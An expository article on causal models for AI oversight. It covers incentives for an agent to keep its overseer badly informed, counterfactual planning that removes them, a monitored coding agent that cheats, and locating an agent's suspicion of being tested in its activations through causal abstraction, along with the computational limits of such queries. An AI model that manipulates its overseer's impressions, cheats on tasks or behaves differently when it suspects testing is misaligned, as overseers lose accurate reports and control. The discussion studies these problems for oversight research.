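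An agent that earns reward through approval may gain from keeping its overseer badly informed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such motives using causal graphs that mark which variables are decisions and which are rewards. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can obtain more reward by influencing that variable. Formally, the incentive exists if expected reward would change when the agent's decision stayed the same but the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, which is a nested counterfactual. Suppose an honest report leads to approval in 60% of cases and a misleading one in 90%. If the agent reports honestly but the overseer gets the impression the misleading report would have created, approval rises from 60% to 90%. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the overseer's impression.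 Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows in the graph leads from the decision through the variable to the reward.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes removing incentives of this kind by changing the model in which the agent plans. The agent looks for the best action in a *planning world* that deliberately differs from the real one, then carries out that action in reality. In one design, people can revise the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but in the planning world the current reward function stays in force, so the agent gains nothing there by manipulating the people at the terminal.

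In diagram terms, this design cuts the wire from people's future input to the reward. Despite its name, it uses a prediction under an intervention, with no cap comparing the outcome with facts from another world. It works only for the wires the designer has cut, so if the agent could still earn more in the planning world by influencing people in some other way, it would still have an incentive to do so. The design also doesn't reveal what an informed overseer would approve, but it removes one reason for the agent to leave the overseer uninformed.

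### Feedback between agent and overseer

The queries so far place the overseer either before the agent or after it. In practice, the overseer and the agent react to each other. If the monitor's flags affect the operator's warnings, for example, the causal graph has a cycle. A cycle has no meaning in these diagrams, because each box needs its inputs before it can produce an output. Lorenz and Tull cover only acyclic models and leave cyclic ones to future work.

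The usual solution is to *unroll* the loop in time, with a separate copy of every variable for each run:

W₁ → C₁ → F₁ → W₂ → C₂ → F₂ → W₃ → …

Suppose the operator gives the coding agent no warning on its first run and after that warns it exactly when the monitor flagged the previous run. The monitor flags 52% of unwarned runs and 45% of warned ones. If w is the share of warned runs at one step, the share at the next step is 0.52(1 − w) + 0.45w = 0.52 − 0.07w. The share starts at 0, rises to 52% on the second run, falls to 48.4% on the third, and settles at 48.6%. The rate of cheating starts at 60% and settles at about 55.1%.

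Unrolling requires the asker to choose the length of a step. For warnings, each step can be a whole run. When an agent argues with its overseer, each message needs its own step, because every message can change the next. The same is true of the AISI replays, where changing one action can change the simulated response, and so everything the model does afterward. A counterfactual about turn 50 therefore has 50 copies of the agent's function in each world, and its answer depends on the randomness at every turn after the first difference.

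If the agent keeps notes on earlier warnings, the diagram also needs a memory wire from each run to the next. If the developer uses the monitor's flags to train the agent, the agent's weights change, so the diagram needs a variable for them and a *training* box that takes the old weights and the flags and produces new weights.

Mythos 5's reasoning may come from its training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions allow them to complete their tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. In the unrolled diagram, this claim concerns boxes far below the incident. Editing the model's notes would not change those boxes, so testing the claim would require retraining the model with different rewards. The AISI researchers lacked the information about training they needed to investigate further.

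## Matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model

To ask how an AI would act if it didn't suspect it was being tested, we first have to find that suspicion inside its neural network. The network consists of layers of numbers, called *activations*, and each layer is a deterministic function of the one before. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that any neural network is formally a causal model. This doesn't guarantee that its variables mean anything to a person.

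*Causal abstraction* is one way to give them a meaning. It relates a detailed causal model, such as a network, to a simpler one with named variables, so that matching interventions on the two give matching results. Suppose that in the simple model a warning raises suspicion, and suspicion makes cheating less likely. If a researcher could show that this model is an abstraction of the network, changing the corresponding activations would count as setting the level of suspicion.

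### Two routes to the same answer

An abstraction needs a translation map τ, which turns states of the network into values of the simple model's variables. It also needs a pairing between interventions on the network and interventions on the simple model. For every pair, two routes must then lead to the same answer:

```
  simple output        simple output
       |                     |
      [τ]                [simple]
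       |                     |
   [network]      =         [τ]
       |                     |
 network input         network input
```

On the left, we run the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then run the simple model. If the intervention sets a variable, the imposed value is one of the inputs, so τ translates it too. In symbols, the *consistency equation* is

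τ ∘ Q<sub>L</sub> = Q<sub>H</sub> ∘ τ

where Q<sub>L</sub> is the low-level model under its intervention and Q<sub>H</sub> is the high-level model under the matching one. The map τ must be deterministic and must reach every value of the simple variables, so that the simple model contains no values without a counterpart in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c. A simple model of how it does this first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. For the *base* input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the *source* input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. An *interchange intervention* runs the model on the base input but sets S to its value on the source input, so the simple model outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

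To test the network, a researcher records the activations that supposedly carry S in the source run, pastes them into the base run and reads the output. This is also called activation patching. An output of 12 would agree with the simple model. An output of 6 would mean that the pasted activations had no effect, and 15 would mean that they carried c as well.

It also agrees with two other models. Every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so importing the sum of any two of them adds 6. A less regular source tells the models apart:

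| Intermediate sum | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + c | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 13 = 15 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

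### Natural transformations between queries

Lorenz and Tull describe all common forms of causal abstraction with one definition. They treat a model as a way to answer *queries*, which are questions whose answers are channels. For the adder, one query is how the output depends on a, b and c. Another is how the output depends on c and S when S is set from outside the model.

The network and the simple model each turn queries into channels. In category theory, a *natural transformation* is a family of maps from one such set of channels to another, for which applying a map before a channel gives the same result as applying one after it. For queries, this property is the consistency equation, so Lorenz and Tull can describe an abstraction as a natural transformation between queries. Abstractions described this way can be chained, so if a medium-sized model is an abstraction of the network and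 a small model is an abstraction of the medium-sized one, then the small model is an abstraction of the network.

Queries can be paired in either direction. In an example that Lorenz and Tull take from earlier work, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign that can use two advertisements. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes, which requires at least 50 yes votes.

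- A *downward* abstraction assigns one low-level query to each high-level query. "Set the number of yes votes in group 1", with the number left open, corresponds to "set the votes of persons 1 to 33".
- An *upward* abstraction assigns high-level queries to low-level ones. "Persons 1 to 20 vote yes and persons 21 to 33 vote no" corresponds to "group 1 casts 20 yes votes". About 573 million other choices of 20 voters correspond to the same high-level query.

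The downward pairing would identify which of a network's activations carry suspicion, and the upward pairing would identify which patterns of those activations count as high suspicion. According to Lorenz and Tull, earlier work on causal abstraction used only the upward form. They consider the downward form more fundamental because most established definitions take that form when the values are left open, and filling in the values recovers the upward form.

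Tull and colleagues had used a similar approach in 2024 to ask which AI models are interpretable. They describe a model as a diagram together with an implementation, and ask whether people can attach a meaning to the diagram's wires and boxes. Linear, rule-based and causal models do well by this standard. An ordinary neural network also has a diagram, but usually only its inputs and outputs have a clear meaning. Abstraction leaves the network unchanged and connects it to a second diagram whose inner wires also have meanings.

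### Which interventions have to agree

The definitions in Lorenz and Tull's paper differ mainly in how much they require to match:

| Version | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Constructive | The results of setting any simple variables to any values. Each simple variable has its own group of activations. |
| Interchange | The same, but only for values that arise from actual inputs |
| Distributed | Either of the above, after a change of coordinates on the activations |
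| Counterfactual | Joint outcomes in several worlds that share their background variables |
| Mechanism-level | Each box of the simple model and the part of the network that implements it, in addition to the constructive conditions |

The *interchange* version is the easiest to test, but it covers less. If a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9, S lies between 2 and 18. A network that gives nonsense when S is set to 100 would still pass every interchange test. A researcher would need the constructive version to steer an AI by setting its suspicion far above any level that occurs naturally.

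The *distributed* version allows a concept to be spread over several activations. Suppose the adder has two hidden activations, h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and outputs h₁. The activations are 6 and 0 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 for the source (4, 5, 6). Pasting h₁ from the source gives 15, pasting h₂ gives 6, and pasting both gives 15, none of which is the expected 12. But we can recover S as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c as (h₁ − h₂)/2. In these new coordinates, we take S = 9 from the source and keep c = 3 from the base. Converting back gives h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6, so the network outputs 12. Lorenz and Tull treat this as two successive abstractions. The first rewrites the network in new coordinates without losing information, and the second maps the result to the simple model.

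The *counterfactual* version matters for questions about individual runs. Models A and B of the coding agent predict the same results for every intervention, so each is an abstraction of the other by the constructive definition. But they predict different fractions of runs in which the agent would cheat whether or not it was warned, so neither is a counterfactual abstraction of the other. So someone who has tested a simple model of an agent only with single interventions can't rely on it to determine whether a particular run would still have gone wrong.

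### Agreement box by box

Lorenz and Tull's *mechanism-level* abstraction is a new and stronger requirement, under which each box in the simple model must correspond to part of the network. The other versions require only that the simple model give the right results. For example, a simple model might contain a variable Y that is always 5 and has no causes. In the network, two activations represent Y, one equal to X + 5 and the other equal to X, where X is a separate variable. The translation subtracts the second from the first, which gives 5 whatever X is, so every intervention has matching results in the simple model and the network. But the network computes both activations from X, while the simple model's box for Y has no inputs, so no part of the network implements that box.

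Lorenz and Tull prove that, for deterministic models, a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanism level exactly when every path into a variable's group of low-level variables from another group passes through the groups for that variable's direct causes. The example fails this condition because X influences the group for Y although the simple model does not list X as a cause of Y. When the boxes are random, it is also required that no two boxes in the simple model share any of their inner workings.

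Using these conditions, a researcher can locate each mechanism in the network. With a mechanism-level abstraction, we could identify the part that turns suspicion into more cautious conduct, as well as the activations that carry the suspicion. Such abstractions can also be defined without mentioning interventions, by requiring the individual boxes to match and the overall diagrams to fit together. The voting example satisfies the conditions, but Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions do.

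Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had independently defined abstractions as natural transformations. They map each diagram of the simple model to a diagram of the detailed model and require a deterministic translation between the two. They represent interventions by the diagrams in which no box appears more than once, and state that only one such diagram exists for any choice of inputs and outputs.

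Lorenz and Tull show that this is false even with two variables. In the coding agent's model, one diagram from warnings to cheating feeds the given warning into the *cheat* box. Another discards the given warning and feeds in the result of the coin toss instead. Neither diagram repeats a box, but when the input is "warned", the first gives a cheating rate of 50% and the second 55%. Only the first represents an intervention on the warning. Lorenz and Tull repair the definition by allowing only the diagrams that belong to do-interventions.

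The repair has a side effect. Englberger and Dhami present a theorem that their definition is equivalent to an ordinary notion of abstraction between causal models with probabilities. Lorenz and Tull find that the repaired definition is narrower and covers only mechanism-level abstractions. Their counterexample involves a value that the detailed model computes once and uses twice, while the simple model has a separate box for each use:

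```
   X     Y              X     Y
   |     |              |     |
  [c]   [d]            [c]   [d]
   |     |              |     |
   +--o--+             [e]   [e]
      |                 |     |
     [e]                +--o--+
      |                    |
      W                    W
```

If e is deterministic, both drawings give the same results under every intervention. But the general rules of a Markov category do not make them equal as diagrams, because those rules do not allow e to slide through the copying dot. For a neural network, it is reasonable to add the rule that every box is deterministic, which makes the two drawings equal. The distinction matters again once the model includes a random sampler.

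Englberger and Dhami also consider the case where a network represents more concepts than it has activations, which a simple change of coordinates cannot solve. For example, a network might represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Moving one unit along the first direction then lowers the reading along each of the others by half a unit, so changing one concept disturbs the others. They describe this with a looser kind of map between categories. In their account, training a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, amounts to looking for a natural transformation to a model in which the concepts are separate.

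A second definition in their paper reverses the direction of the translation. It groups low-level values that respond in the same way to earlier variables, whereas the usual direction groups values that have the same effect on later ones. In a version of the voting example, the reversed translation can put two voters in the same group if the advertisements affect them equally, even if one favoured the proposal more from the start.

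### Flexible maps match almost anything

The distributed version permits any reversible change of coordinates, and this freedom is the basis of the main objection to causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the change of coordinates, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it under interchange interventions. The proof relies on these assumptions:

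- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and activations to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, this almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, before they are trained.

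This example shows how a match can be uninformative. A network's hidden layer holds three whole numbers a, b and c unchanged, and its last layer adds them. The algorithm it is compared with first computes V, which records whether the total is odd or even. The algorithm then returns the correct total if V is right and the total plus one if V is wrong. On ordinary inputs V is always right, so the algorithm adds correctly.

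The network contains no step that checks for odd and even numbers, but we can choose coordinates that make it match:

| Hidden layer | Meaning in the new coordinates | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | V is right, and the numbers are a, b and c | a + b + c |
| (a + ½, b + ½, c) | V is wrong, and the numbers are a, b and c | a + b + c + 1 |

For example, suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), with the even total 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), with the odd total 15. Copying V = "odd" from the source into the base run makes V wrong, so the algorithm returns 7. In the network, the new coordinates convert this combination to the hidden layer (1.5, 2.5, 3), which also sums to 7. The outputs match for every other pair of inputs too. The match is perfect because the change of coordinates itself distinguishes odd from even, and it produces the right outputs by using hidden states that no real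 input produces.

The trick could fail if the hidden layer had discarded some information. For instance, a layer that held only a + b and c could not match the algorithm that adds b and c first, because b can't be recovered from those two values.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and finding one might be infeasible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility and measured their interchange intervention accuracy. The simplest maps used groups of individual activations. Linear maps could also rotate or reflect a layer's activations. The most flexible maps were reversible neural networks.

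In their first task, the input is two pairs of short lists of numbers. The correct output is "true" if the lists are equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. A small three-layer network learned this with over 99% accuracy. One candidate algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network computed the equalities. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where this happened. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

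None of the three kinds of map matched the network to an algorithm that stores the first list as its intermediate value, and each scored about 50%. Further tests suggested that the network contained the information but that the non-linear map was too small to use it.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

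| Network | Solves the task? | Match with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | No | Perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Good, but lower than with random weights |
| 160 and 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, and even before it began. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

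A random network can score 100% because every test includes an intervention. The altered activations pass through the trained map, which can learn to produce whatever activations lead to the right name. The accuracy therefore measures the map and the network together.

### One network, several explanations

Even without such flexible maps, there may be more than one match. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions, which combine true and false inputs into a true or false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation, which is infeasible for a language model.

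Every case examined had more than one explanation. Several *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, could account for the same network, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from the algorithm instead also gave multiple explanations. Several algorithms matched one network under interventions, and a single algorithm matched different parts of the network's activation space.

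The adder shows how this can happen with linear maps alone. In the network that keeps a, b and c and adds them at the end, a rotation can make one coordinate proportional to a + b and another to a − b. Copying the first coordinate from the source (4, 6, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives a + b = 10 and leaves a − b = −1 and c = 3. The hidden layer becomes (4.5, 5.5, 3) and the output is 13, as the first simple model predicts. Rotating towards b + c instead gives a hidden layer of (1, 7, 8) and an output of 16, as the second model predicts. A similar rotation matches the third model.

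All three models correctly predict the effects of interventions, since a researcher who sets "a + b" to 10 does get an output of 13. But none of them describes a separate step in the network, which adds all three numbers at once. Whether this is a problem depends on what the match is for. If we want to change an AI's behavior, it may be enough that setting "suspicion" works reliably. To claim that the AI was suspicious during a particular run, we would have to rule out other variables that match equally well but had different values in that run. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, and agreement under interventions would be only one of them.

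### Which restrictions exclude the empty matches

The most common reply to the objection is to restrict the change of coordinates. If every simple variable must have its own group of activations, the odd-or-even algorithm no longer matches. V depends on all three numbers, so importing it would mean pasting the whole hidden layer, and the output would be 15 instead of 7. But this restriction also rejects the adder with activations a + b + c and a + b − c, which does contain S. Allowing only linear maps handles both cases correctly. Linear maps find S in the second network, and they cannot produce the odd-or-even match, because changing an imported linear coordinate changes the sum proportionally, while oddness flips back and forth.

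Linear maps do not distinguish between the three ways of grouping a, b and c, and they would miss any concept that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such concepts. In the naming task, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance, so they are tempted to trust linear maps there, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they admit that no principled way to do this is known. Researchers who trained *probes*, small models that read a concept off a network's activations, had the same debate earlier and did not settle it.

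Another reply is to test the map on interventions not used in its training. Sutter and colleagues did this routinely, and their maps passed when the new cases resembled the old ones. When the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. Tests on new kinds of input therefore detect maps that memorise, but not maps that have learned a general rule of their own. The coordinates in the odd-or-even example work for all whole numbers, including untested ones.

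Requiring agreement at the mechanism level does not exclude that example either. In the new coordinates, the network computes V and the three numbers from the input, then computes the output from them. This has the same structure as the algorithm, and each box agrees with its counterpart. The mechanism-level conditions concern which variables influence which, and the change of coordinates has already created a variable with the right influences.

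The categorical definition on its own therefore does not rule out empty matches. It requires translations to be deterministic and to reach every value of the simpler model. It also requires changes of coordinates to be reversible and to keep the model free of cycles. None of these conditions limits how complicated the maps can be. Checking every possible value of V instead of only the imported ones would not help, because V has only two values and both occur on real inputs.

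The definition excludes the perfect scores on untrained networks, because Lorenz and Tull's versions require agreement for every query, including the one with no intervention, where an untrained network gives the wrong name. This holds only if we read the network's answer in the normal way, as the name it assigns the highest probability. Their general definition also allows a complicated translation of the output, which could again do the task itself.

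The consistency equation is also exact, whereas researchers usually report agreement in experiments as a percentage. Under the strict definition, a simple model that agrees with a network in 97% of interventions is not an abstraction of it. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate versions to future work, although others have studied them without category theory. Errors can add up along a chain of abstractions. If 5% of cases fail between the network and a medium-sized model and 5% fail between that model and a small one, up to 10% can fail overall.

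A search for suspicion in an AI agent would therefore need safeguards that the definition does not provide. The researchers could fix the family of maps in advance, train a map on one set of exercises, and test it on others with different tools, people and wording. They could also repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If a map found "suspicion" there just as accurately, success on the real agent would not be evidence that the agent represents suspicion.

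## Whether the queries can be computed, and at what cost

Suppose a researcher has found the right activations, named the variables and drawn the query. Getting a number out of the diagram raises three separate questions:

- **Does the answer exist?** For the coding run that cheated, the log allows anything from 1/6 to 5/6, so there is no single answer to compute.
- **Can any program compute it?** Some conditional probabilities are well defined, yet no program can calculate them.
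- **How long does it take?** If a computer picks a random 256-bit key and publishes a securely scrambled version, a program could recover the key by trying all 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, but it would never finish in practice.

### Conditionals that no program can compute

A distribution is computable if a program with access to coin tosses can sample from it to any desired accuracy. Nearly every distribution that people write down is computable, but its conditional distributions may not be.

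*Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi, 2016) gives a simple example using a number α between 0 and 1. No program can compute α, but a program can list fractions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that rise towards it. One such α is the sum of 2<sup>−n</sup> over every n for which the nth program in a list of all computer programs eventually halts. Running more programs for longer gives totals that approach α, but we never learn how close they are.

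We draw x and y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If y is below a₁, we replace x with 0. If y is between a₁ and a₂, we round x down to one binary digit, if y is between a₂ and a₃, to two digits, and so on. If y is above α, we leave x unchanged. A program can sample from this distribution. For example, it can produce the first ten binary digits of x by comparing y only with a₁ to a₁₀.

Suppose we observe an x whose binary expansion never terminates. This x was not rounded, so y must be uniformly distributed between α and 1. This conditional distribution is simple, but its density is 1/(1 − α), so a program that computed it would also let us compute α.

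*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs an example in which the difficulty can't be blamed on the abrupt difference between rounded and unrounded values of x, which no finite number of digits can reveal. The example picks a program N from the list, numbered from 0, with probability (4/5) · 5<sup>−n</sup> for program n. It then runs the program and writes one binary digit of a number X per step. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that at the step where the program halts, the digit is 0 with probability 2/3. N and X are again easy to sample.

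If program n never halts, X is uniform and has density 1. If it halts at step k, the density is 4/3 for numbers whose digit at that step is 0 and 2/3 for the others. Bayes' formula gives the probability of each program after we observe x:

P(N = n | x) = p(x | n) · P(N = n) / Σ<sub>m</sub> p(x | m) · P(N = m)

The denominator equals 4/15 times the sum t₀ + t₁/5 + t₂/25 + …, where t<sub>m</sub> is 3 if program m never halts and either 2 or 4 if it does. These values are the digits of the sum in base 5, so if the sum begins 3.42, program 0 runs forever and programs 1 and 2 halt. We can find the denominator from the conditional probability of a single program that obviously runs forever, because this equals the program's prior probability divided by the denominator. A program that could compute the conditional could therefore determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that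 no program can do this.

Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program computes this conditional distribution on any set of observations whose total probability exceeds 5/6. They also smooth the construction so that the conditional distribution varies continuously everywhere, but it is still non-computable.

Conditioning on a single point is difficult because an approximation to the joint distribution, however close, does not constrain the conditional at that point. Moving a billionth of the total probability onto the observed value barely changes the joint distribution, but it can change the conditional at that value to any distribution.

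The theorem that conditionals exist on standard Borel spaces does not guarantee an algorithm for computing them. In a diagram, the box for a conditional looks like any other box, but there may be no program that computes it. If we allowed only boxes that a program can compute, we would still have a Markov category, but some of its joint distributions would have no conditional.

### When conditioning is computable

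Ackerman and colleagues identify several common situations in which these obstacles disappear:

- The observation takes separate values, such as "alarm" and "silent", each with positive probability.
- The observation has a bounded density for each possible cause, and a program can compute these densities.
- The observation is a number U plus independent noise E, and the noise has a bounded density that a program can compute.

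The third condition follows from the second. If the noise has density p<sub>E</sub>, the density of the observation x, given U = u, is p<sub>E</sub>(x − u). This works even if conditioning on U is impossible. As the noise shrinks, the answer approaches the noise-free conditional, but no general program can compute how small the noise must be for a desired accuracy.

Huang, Morrisett and Spitters (2018) conclude in *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* that a general-purpose probabilistic programming language therefore cannot support conditioning for every model it can express. They add that such pathological cases do not come up in practice. An overseer's records are finite anyway. A monitor that stores its suspicion score to two decimal places has 101 possible outputs between 0 and 1, so the first condition applies to every score that can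 occur. The amount of computation required is the more common obstacle.

### Summing over wires

Computing a probability from a diagram of finite tables means adding one term for every combination of values on the inner wires. If there are 100 inner wires and each can take two values, the sum has 2<sup>100</sup> terms, about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The order of summation can make a huge difference to the amount of computation. If the 100 variables form a chain, we can sum over the first wire, keep a table with two entries for the second, and continue along the chain. Each of the 99 steps takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 396 multiplications.

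*Treewidth* measures how well this works for a given diagram. We first connect every variable to its direct causes, and connect causes that share an effect. We then remove the variables one at a time, connecting all of a variable's remaining neighbours to each other before we remove it. Each variable forms a group with the neighbours it has when it is removed, and the width of the removal order is the size of the largest group minus one. The treewidth is the smallest width of any order. A chain has treewidth 1. The diagram of warnings, difficulty, cheating and flags has treewidth 2, because its largest group contains the warning, the difficulty and the cheating.

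The time required grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables, so a network with thousands of variables can be easier than a small, densely connected one. Language models are hard because every token depends on all the tokens before it. Every pair of tokens is therefore connected, and a text of n tokens has treewidth n − 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible replies of 50 tokens, and this method can't find the exact probability that a reply describes a plan to cheat any faster than by going through them all.

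Some diagrams are hard for every known method. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) shows how to turn a constraint puzzle into a diagram. Each unknown has a box that picks its value at random, each constraint has a box that checks whether two of the unknowns satisfy it, and a chain of "and" boxes combines the results. In the paper's example, there are four unknowns with three possible values each. Only 3 of the 81 combinations meet all four constraints, so the last box outputs "true" with probability 3/81.

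Computing this probability amounts to counting the solutions. The class NP contains problems that ask whether a solution exists, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the class #P contains problems that ask how many such solutions exist. Exact inference is *#P-hard*, meaning a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard.

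### The price of a second world

A counterfactual diagram contains at least two copies of the model, but this increases treewidth by only a limited amount. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) prove in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* that if the original model has treewidth w, the version with two worlds has treewidth at most 2w + 1, and the version with N worlds has treewidth at most N(w + 1) − 1.

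The proof reuses the removal order of the original model. Whenever that order removes a variable, the new one removes all its copies. Each group then contains at most the old group and its copies in the other worlds, which makes N(w + 1) variables. For a model with treewidth 10 whose variables have two values, the bound gives these table sizes:

| Worlds | Treewidth at most | Entries in the largest table, at most |
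|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 21 | 4.2 million |
| 3 | 32 | 8.6 billion |

With two worlds, the number of steps is roughly the square of the original number. In theory, any model that is easy for predictions is therefore also easy for counterfactuals, but if a prediction already takes a billion steps, squaring that number puts the counterfactual out of reach. Han and colleagues also tested random networks of 50 to 300 variables, not counting the background variables they added. The widths for two worlds were always less than twice those for one, and often much less.

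The bound counts wires but not the values each wire can carry, and this omission matters for background variables. A decision whether to cheat has four response types if it has one two-valued cause. With two such causes there are 16, and with five there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4 billion. Even a model with small treewidth needs an enormous table for a single background variable if it distinguishes all of these types.

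The result also assumes that we know the functions and the distributions of the background variables, which a log of runs does not reveal.

### Searching through all possible models

If the functions are unknown, we can ask whether any causal model fits a list of statements. For the coding agent, the list might be that it cheats in 60% of unwarned runs, that it cheats in 50% of warned runs, and that at least 90% of the unwarned runs that cheated would still have cheated if warned. No model fits, because the last figure can be at most 50/60, or about 83%. Simple arithmetic answers the question for one decision with two outcomes. The general problem is called *causal satisfiability*, and *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) describes it as generally much more daunting than the ordinary satisfiability problem of logic.

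Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, complete a classification of the problem by the level of the causal hierarchy and by the arithmetic that the statements use:

| Arithmetic in the statements | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and multiplication | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition and compact sums | NP<sup>PP</sup> | PSPACE | NEXP |
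| Addition, multiplication and compact sums | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

Each entry is the class for which the problem is *complete*, meaning that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. NP<sup>PP</sup> is NP with instant answers from a solver for certain counting problems. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A proposed solution to a problem in NEXP may take exponentially long just to write down. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and succ-∃ℝ is its counterpart for exponentially large systems with a short description.

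A compact sum uses one symbol for adding over all values of a variable. Without it, a sum over 30 two-valued variables takes 2<sup>30</sup> written terms. Discarding a wire in a string diagram is a compact sum, so the last two rows are the ones that apply to diagrams.

In the third row, each level is harder than the one before, assuming that the three classes differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved. In the last row, all the levels are equally hard. Statements of independence, such as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y), require multiplication, so an overseer who adds them to the list already faces the hardest class in the table, and adding counterfactuals makes the problem no harder in the worst case.

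### Lower bounds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many results about the limits of algorithms relied on an unproved assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false unknowns, takes at least c<sup>n</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 1. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

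Kwisthout and colleagues had used the hypothesis explicitly. They proved that if it holds, no algorithm can perform inference in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of unlimited treewidth. Small treewidth would then be necessary for fast inference as well as sufficient. The proof is still valid, but since its assumption is false, it no longer sets any limit. Other results used weaker assumptions or none:

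| Result | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some computable distributions have non-computable conditionals | Nothing | Stands |
| Exact inference is #P-hard | Nothing | Stands |
| Fast inference requires small treewidth | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |
| Finding a diagram's treewidth to within 0.005% is NP-hard | Nothing | Stands |
| Finding it exactly takes exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |
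| Satisfiability is complete for the classes in the table above | Nothing | Stands |

The two results about finding the treewidth come from *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (Bonnet, 2024). In practice, software uses rules of thumb to find a good order for the summation.

The refutation does not make inference fast. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>√n</sup> steps, for example, would violate the hypothesis but would still need 2<sup>100</sup> steps for 10,000 unknowns. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

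The lost result may be replaceable, because Kwisthout and colleagues needed the hypothesis only for a lower bound on constraint puzzles. Their translation from puzzles to diagrams doesn't use it, so a new lower bound for puzzles would carry over to diagrams. Another approach compares problems with each other instead of estimating running times. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout treat the number of variables as a separate measure of difficulty and identify the complexity class for which inference is then complete.

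### A matrix permanent as a diagram

A proof from November 2026 sets a different kind of limit, on the *permanent* of a square matrix, without relying on any unproved assumption. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), it is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, which gives 8 − 3 = 5. Computers can find determinants quickly even for large matrices.

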